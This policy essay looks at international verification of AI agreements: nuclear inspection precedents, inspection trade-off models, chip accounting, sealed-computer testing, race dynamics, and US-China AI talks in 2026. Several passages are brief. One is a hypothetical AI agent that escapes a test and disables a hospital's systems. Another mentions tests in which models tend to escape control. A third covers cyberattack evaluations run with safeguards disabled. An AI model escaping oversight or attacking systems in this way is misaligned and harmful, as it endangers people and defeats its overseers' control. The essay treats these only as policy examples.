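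Inspectors can catch a government lying without help from journalists or opposition parties. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had extracted a small amount of plutonium from nuclear fuel on one occasion. Inspectors took samples, and the chemical traces showed that it had done so several times. North Korea still refused to let the agency examine two suspected waste sites, but other governments learned that its declaration was false. It had taken them 17 years to learn the truth about the Soviet biological weapons.

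Democracies have also left things out of their declarations. South Korean scientists enriched a small quantity of uranium in 2000 without reporting it to the IAEA, and the government disclosed this only in 2004, when new inspection rules were about to make discovery much more likely. The prospect of inspection was the deciding factor in both Koreas.

The Soviet Union began accepting foreign monitors while it was still a one-party state. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, started several initiatives between 1986 and 1989 that opened Soviet nuclear weapons and missile defence work to international scrutiny, according to Frank von Hippel's contribution to the University of Copenhagen's *Abstracts for Open World Conference 2025* (2025). American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia from 1988, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, under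 a treaty banning medium-range missiles. Gorbachev was loosening censorship at home in the same years, so the two kinds of openness may have reinforced each other. But under the same political system, his government was still hiding its biological weapons and lying to foreigners about them.

### Why inspectors who keep secrets learn more

Governments also watch each other with satellites and spies, and they often find violations that inspectors miss. They then face what Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the disclosure dilemma. A government that publishes a satellite photograph of a hidden reactor exposes the violation, but also shows how good its cameras are. If it publishes a recorded telephone call, the other side will try to find out how the call was recorded. The government may therefore say nothing and let the violation continue.

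In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue that an international body can solve this problem if it can keep secrets. A government shows the intelligence to the body, which checks it, sends its own inspectors, and acts on what they find without revealing the source. In the North Korean case, American officials showed satellite photographs of the suspected waste sites to the IAEA's governing board at a closed meeting in February 1993. The agency then demanded to inspect the sites.

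Carnegie and Carson compiled data on intelligence disclosures and examined all known cases of countries seeking nuclear weapons. They found that member states shared more intelligence after the IAEA became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, they extend the argument to other fields, including trade, where companies may have evidence of a violation but fear that revealing it would help their competitors.

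The finding about shared intelligence is easier to accept than the one about fewer hidden facilities. The IAEA improved its protection of secrets in the 1990s, when it also gained stronger inspection rights and the end of the Cold War changed many countries' reasons for wanting a bomb. These causes are hard to separate, and nobody can count facilities that are still hidden. Even so, the basic mechanism is plausible. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers shared intelligence critical to checking arms control agreements, despite the risks to both sides.

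One of those risks is manipulation, since a country with many satellites can decide which violations the inspectors hear about and might feed them false evidence. Before the invasion of Iraq, the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's experts soon found that they were forgeries, and its director said so publicly in March 2003. He could do this without exposing anyone's sources, much as a good domestic overseer reads secret material and publishes a judgement on it.

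The public can still learn very little under this arrangement. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that publicising violations can weaken the rules, because other states learn how common cheating is and feel more threatened by it. Governments that understand this risk publicise only some violations. Their reasoning may be sound, but it also gives them a respectable excuse for hiding an ally's misconduct, and citizens who see only the published cases can't tell whether their government is protecting the rules or the ally.

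### Necessary, helpful or neither?

Openness between states does not require democracy at home. Inspectors can work in a country where nobody dares to criticise the government if they can measure what matters, as they can with plutonium. Democracy helps more when measurement is difficult, because the best evidence may then come from a person who knows the truth. But it has this advantage only if the law protects that person and more than a few loyal officials know the secret. A democracy that hides its AI test results from legislators and punishes employees who talk loses much of its credibility abroad.

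Openness between states isn't necessary for openness at home either. A government can publish its rules for reviewing AI models whatever its rivals do, as the United States published the size of its nuclear stockpile. An agreement to share information with a rival helps because it removes the best argument for withholding more sensitive facts, such as how strong a country's models are. Officials can no longer claim that publishing these facts would inform the rival, though they can still worry about terrorists or other countries learning them.

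Openness between states does not automatically produce openness at home, or the reverse. Much depends on the negotiators, as two nuclear treaties show. Under the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that they could publish most of the data they exchanged on their nuclear forces, including the numbers of missiles at particular bases. Under New START, signed in 2010, the United States and Russia again exchanged detailed data, but the public was normally entitled only to the totals, even though Russia had held elections in the meantime and the two countries were no longer officially enemies.

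## What would states have to show each other about AI, and would the public see it?

No treaty like START exists for AI. Two governments that wanted one would first have to find something each could safely show the other. That may be harder than it was with missiles, because an inspector could steal a large AI model much more easily than a missile. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, would fit on a portable drive, and anyone with the right chips could run them.

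### How much openness is enough?

Arms races are expensive, and the countries in them could often save money by negotiating the same result. People usually say these countries don't negotiate because they fear cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think this explanation is incomplete, because a country can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like. But inspectors would then also see things that would be useful in a war.

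In their model, state A inspects and state B could secretly arm. Call τ the chance that A catches an attempt. An agreement that depends on inspections can work only if

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

If the level of inspection is below τ_min, B expects to gain from cheating. If it is above τ_max, A learns so much about B that it would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit what it has learned, than keep the agreement. If τ_min is higher than τ_max, no level of inspection can sustain the agreement.

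Leaving out the discounting of future gains, B won't cheat if

(λ + (1 − λ)τ) × R ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds before A can react, G is what success is worth to B, k is the cost of trying, and R is the benefit B would lose if the agreement ended. B loses R if the attempt succeeds, because A then sees the new weapon, or if it fails and A detects it. A will keep its word only if it gets at least as much from the agreement as it could gain by exploiting the inspections.

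Suppose B is considering secretly training a banned AI model. An attempt costs 1 and has a 20% chance of success, which would be worth 35, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 35 − 1 = 6. If the agreement is worth 10 to B and A catches a share τ of attempts, B's expected loss from cheating is (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 10. Cheating doesn't pay if this is at least 6, so A must catch at least half of all attempts. Suppose the agreement is worth 4 to A, and perfect inspections would give A secrets worth 10, with weaker inspections giving a proportionate share. A then keeps its word only if 10τ ≤ 4, so its inspections can catch at most 40% of attempts. No agreement is possible, and with these numbers dividing the benefits differently wouldn't help. But if engineers invent inspections that reveal half as much, the upper limit rises to 80%, and an agreement is possible if inspections catch between 50% and 80% of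 attempts.

In the model, a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. The main results also hold when both states can arm.

Coe and Vaynman's historical evidence includes Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could count. They failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would reveal its weaknesses. These cases and the Cold War account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The trade-off clearly arises in important arms races, but it is harder to show that it was decisive in each one.

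### What could an inspector learn in a data centre?

Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons, because a warship is large and nobody could mistake it for a civilian ship. AI falls in between. The biggest data centres use as much electricity as a city, and satellite images can show them being built. But the images can't show what the chips inside are doing, and training a model for drug design looks much like training one for code-breaking.

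*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that arms control is hardest when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then need close access, which exposes a great deal besides violations. Frontier AI seems to have both features. An inspector inside an AI company might see the model's weights, the company's training methods, its customers' data, or work for the armed forces.

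Democracy can make the trade-off milder. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspections harm a country less if a free press already reports on its affairs and private firms own the sites. This applies to the outside of American data centres, whose size journalists and local planning meetings regularly reveal. It mostly doesn't apply to the inside, because model weights are among the things Washington least wants China to have.

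What inspectors need to see also depends on the agreement's prohibitions. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but only a few can run it afterwards. A limit on training is therefore much easier to check than a limit on use.

### Four ways to check

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier development, and he describes what states would need for a very demanding agreement that bans training above a set amount of computing. More modest agreements could require less. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check each other's compliance in several independent ways, but that many of the tools had yet to be built or tested against determined opponents.

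| Method | What the rival learns | How ready is it? | What the public could learn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip accounting | How many AI chips a country has, and where | Feasible for new chips, harder for those already sold | National totals |
| Data centre inspection | Whether the chips are doing forbidden work | Ready for chips that are switched off; unproven for chips in use | The number of inspections and violations |
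| Tests in sealed computers | A test result, without the model or the questions | Small demonstrations only | The result, if both sides agree |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Whether anyone knows of a secret project | Needs little technology, but a great deal of trust | Little beyond the inspectors' conclusion |

Chip accounting is promising because a small number of factories make nearly all of the best AI chips. Chips already in use are harder to trace, especially smuggled ones, and governments may refuse to count those in military data centres. A country can also use chips abroad. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* reports estimates by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggling,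 although new American restrictions may change this. A count of the chips on Chinese soil would miss all of the rented chips abroad and probably many of the smuggled ones.

For data centres, the aim is to attach monitoring devices that can distinguish forbidden training from permitted work without copying either. Barnett describes a last resort for states that don't trust the devices: disconnect the chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they have no power. This exposes very little, because an idle chip isn't processing any secrets, but nobody can use the chips while they are disconnected. Secret military sites would remain a problem, since a rival can't tell whether a government is hiding AI chips there or something else.

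A sealed computing environment is meant to let two parties who distrust each other run a test together. The developer puts in its model, the foreign tester puts in secret questions, and the machine releases only the score. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this on a small scale with Anthropic and UK AISI, using an old public model in place of a secret one. The method depends on hardware that its owner can't secretly open. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract its protected keys with equipment costing less than $1,000. A government that hosts the machine would have that access and a far larger budget. Joint custody of the machine might help, but each side would then have to trust the people guarding it.

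Interviews rely on there being few people who can advance the most capable models. If fifty of them suddenly stopped publishing and moved to the same town, colleagues would notice. But researchers can move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and interviews would be much less useful if AI systems did most of the research. Interviewees also know their company's methods, so inspectors would need rules about what they may ask. Whistleblowers would need stronger protection than most countries now give them.

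None of these methods requires a government to tell its own citizens anything. But publishing the verdict on compliance would usually be safe, because the rival already has it. A statement such as "Inspectors visited 14 data centres and found one violation" would not help terrorists, and voters could ask which side had broken its promise. Publishing the locations of chips would be riskier, because saboteurs could also use the list.

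### Can knowing a rival's strength make a race more dangerous?

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman used a model to show that better information can make a race more dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, which slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for everyone.

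Suppose two teams have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, and each thinks losing to the other is as bad as a disaster. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, the equations give a safety level of 0.5 for both, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level can be no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other team could overtake it by reducing its own safety. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to about 67%.

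But the risk varies widely around that average. It is 90% if the teams learn that the lead is 0.1, and only 20% if they learn that it is 0.8. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager built a more flexible model in which a small lead makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. They also found that teams compete less fiercely when they discover they are far apart, but may keep cutting safety to get ahead when they discover they are close.

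Armstrong and his colleagues assumed a single race with one winner, no chance to negotiate, and safety work that always slows development. But countries can negotiate, and a second-place AI may still be valuable. They also assumed the danger was already known. A test showing that both sides' AI models tend to escape control would give them new information about that danger and might persuade both to slow down. This is a reason to share evidence about dangers and failed safeguards more freely than exact rankings.

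Reassuring news doesn't always slow a race either. By the end of 1944, scientists on the Manhattan Project had reason to think that Germany wasn't close to a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed.

American officials seem more willing to talk because they think they are ahead. When the two presidents met in Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI talks were possible because the United States was in the lead, and that he doubted they would be the same if China were far ahead, according to insider.gr's *Μπέσεντ*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both are right, exchanging detailed capability scores could be risky, because Beijing might learn that it is closer than it thought, or Washington might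 learn that its confidence was misplaced.

### What Washington and Beijing tell each other

The United States and China have agreed on much less than inspections. In September 2026 they held an AI dialogue in New York during trade talks led by Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the first such dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), although Biden administration officials had held a separate round in Geneva in 2024. Bessent said it was "very important" for the two leading AI powers to be more transparent with each other, according to *透露與何立峰會談「非常成功」 貝森特：美中建立AI對話機制*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. The American trade representative said the AI discussion hadn't touched on export controls.

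Later that week Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the official Chinese account, is a few sentences long and describes the purpose as exchanging views on "AI-related risks and benefits". The White House made a similar announcement, calling it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks what would count as an incident (he suggests a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash) and who on each side would respond.

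Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and disables a Chinese hospital's computers. The US government says it was an accident, but the Chinese government wants proof, because the US would say the same about a deliberate attack. The best proof is the agent's logs, which show what its operators told it to do. However, the logs also show how the agent broke in. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off on a small scale, and officials would handle it better if they had agreed beforehand which parts of a log to share.

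The channel also depends on what each government hears from its own companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that require major developers to report serious incidents. The US federal government asks for such reports but doesn't require them, so Washington might learn of the hospital attack from Beijing. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. That rule would cover the hospital, but not necessarily a Chinese laboratory whose agent had done no visible damage.

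On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a sensible place to start, because testing methods affect results so strongly that two governments could swap scores and still misunderstand each other. Sharing general advice on how to count cheating would also reveal less than sharing a secret set of test questions.

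Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua gave a broader and vaguer account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure "that AI remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement after the talks mentioned the understanding. In November 2024, by contrast, the White House published an account of President Biden and Xi affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

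TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how anyone could, because a drone that waits for a human order looks the same as one that doesn't, and an army could turn one into the other with a software update. Inspectors could be sure only by examining the systems that both militaries protect most carefully. The promise may still influence commanders, but citizens and rivals must rely almost entirely on Bessent's account of what it says.

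Another round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If the incident channel comes into use, each government could publish how often it used the channel and for what general kind of event, which would give the public a reason to ask what had gone wrong.

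### What scientists and government testers publish

Allied governments share more. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since renamed, began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. China isn't a member. The institutes have tested models together and published the results. In their first exercise, they found that small differences in method could change a model's score. They can also exchange unpublished findings, but companies and governments control what each institute sees. For example, the United States reportedly asked for new models to be kept from UK AISI.

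Publishing an assessment is easier when the model comes from a rival country. On 23 July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes the results. The testers gave the models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control, while the best closed American models did so about 20 times on average. K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off system-level safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same performance from them. The assessment appeared about a month after officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing, so the halt had at least one exception.

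Two international groups write about AI for the public. The *International AI Safety Report* is public in full, and its advisers include a Chinese nominee. *Time* reported that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and the General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States voted against. The panel is supposed to review existing research every year, but only on non-military uses of AI.

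These groups can help a government that has no testers of its own, and a finding that Chinese and American scientists both accept is harder to dismiss as propaganda. However, the groups have no power to demand a company's unpublished results or a government's classified ones, so they will miss an alarming capability that only the model's developer knows about.

### What China discloses

China requires more reporting to officials than to the public. A company that offers a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the authorities. National standards describe a test bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that offends "core socialist values". The regulator publishes the names of registered services and their providers but not the test results, so citizens can find out that a chatbot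 passed but not how well it did or what it refused to discuss.

China's rules on software flaws follow a similar pattern. Since 2021, companies have had to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their products within 48 hours, and researchers generally can't publish a flaw before a fix is available. Western analysts have found that some of this information reaches bodies connected to China's intelligence service. The government may so learn of a flaw before the people who need protection from it, a conflict of interest it shares with the NSA.

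Chinese developers voluntarily disclose a good deal, though more about engineering than about danger. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed article in *Nature* describing its R1 model's training methods and some safety tests. Moonshot warns in its release notes for K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, which matters to anyone planning to run it unsupervised.

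Many Chinese companies also publish their models' weights, as Moonshot planned to do with K3. This lets a foreign government, a university or a critic test a model without asking Beijing or the developer, and no treaty inspection would give them as much freedom. But criminals can also get the model and remove its safeguards. And because companies choose which models to release, rival governments would still need another way to learn about the next model while it is running inside the laboratory.
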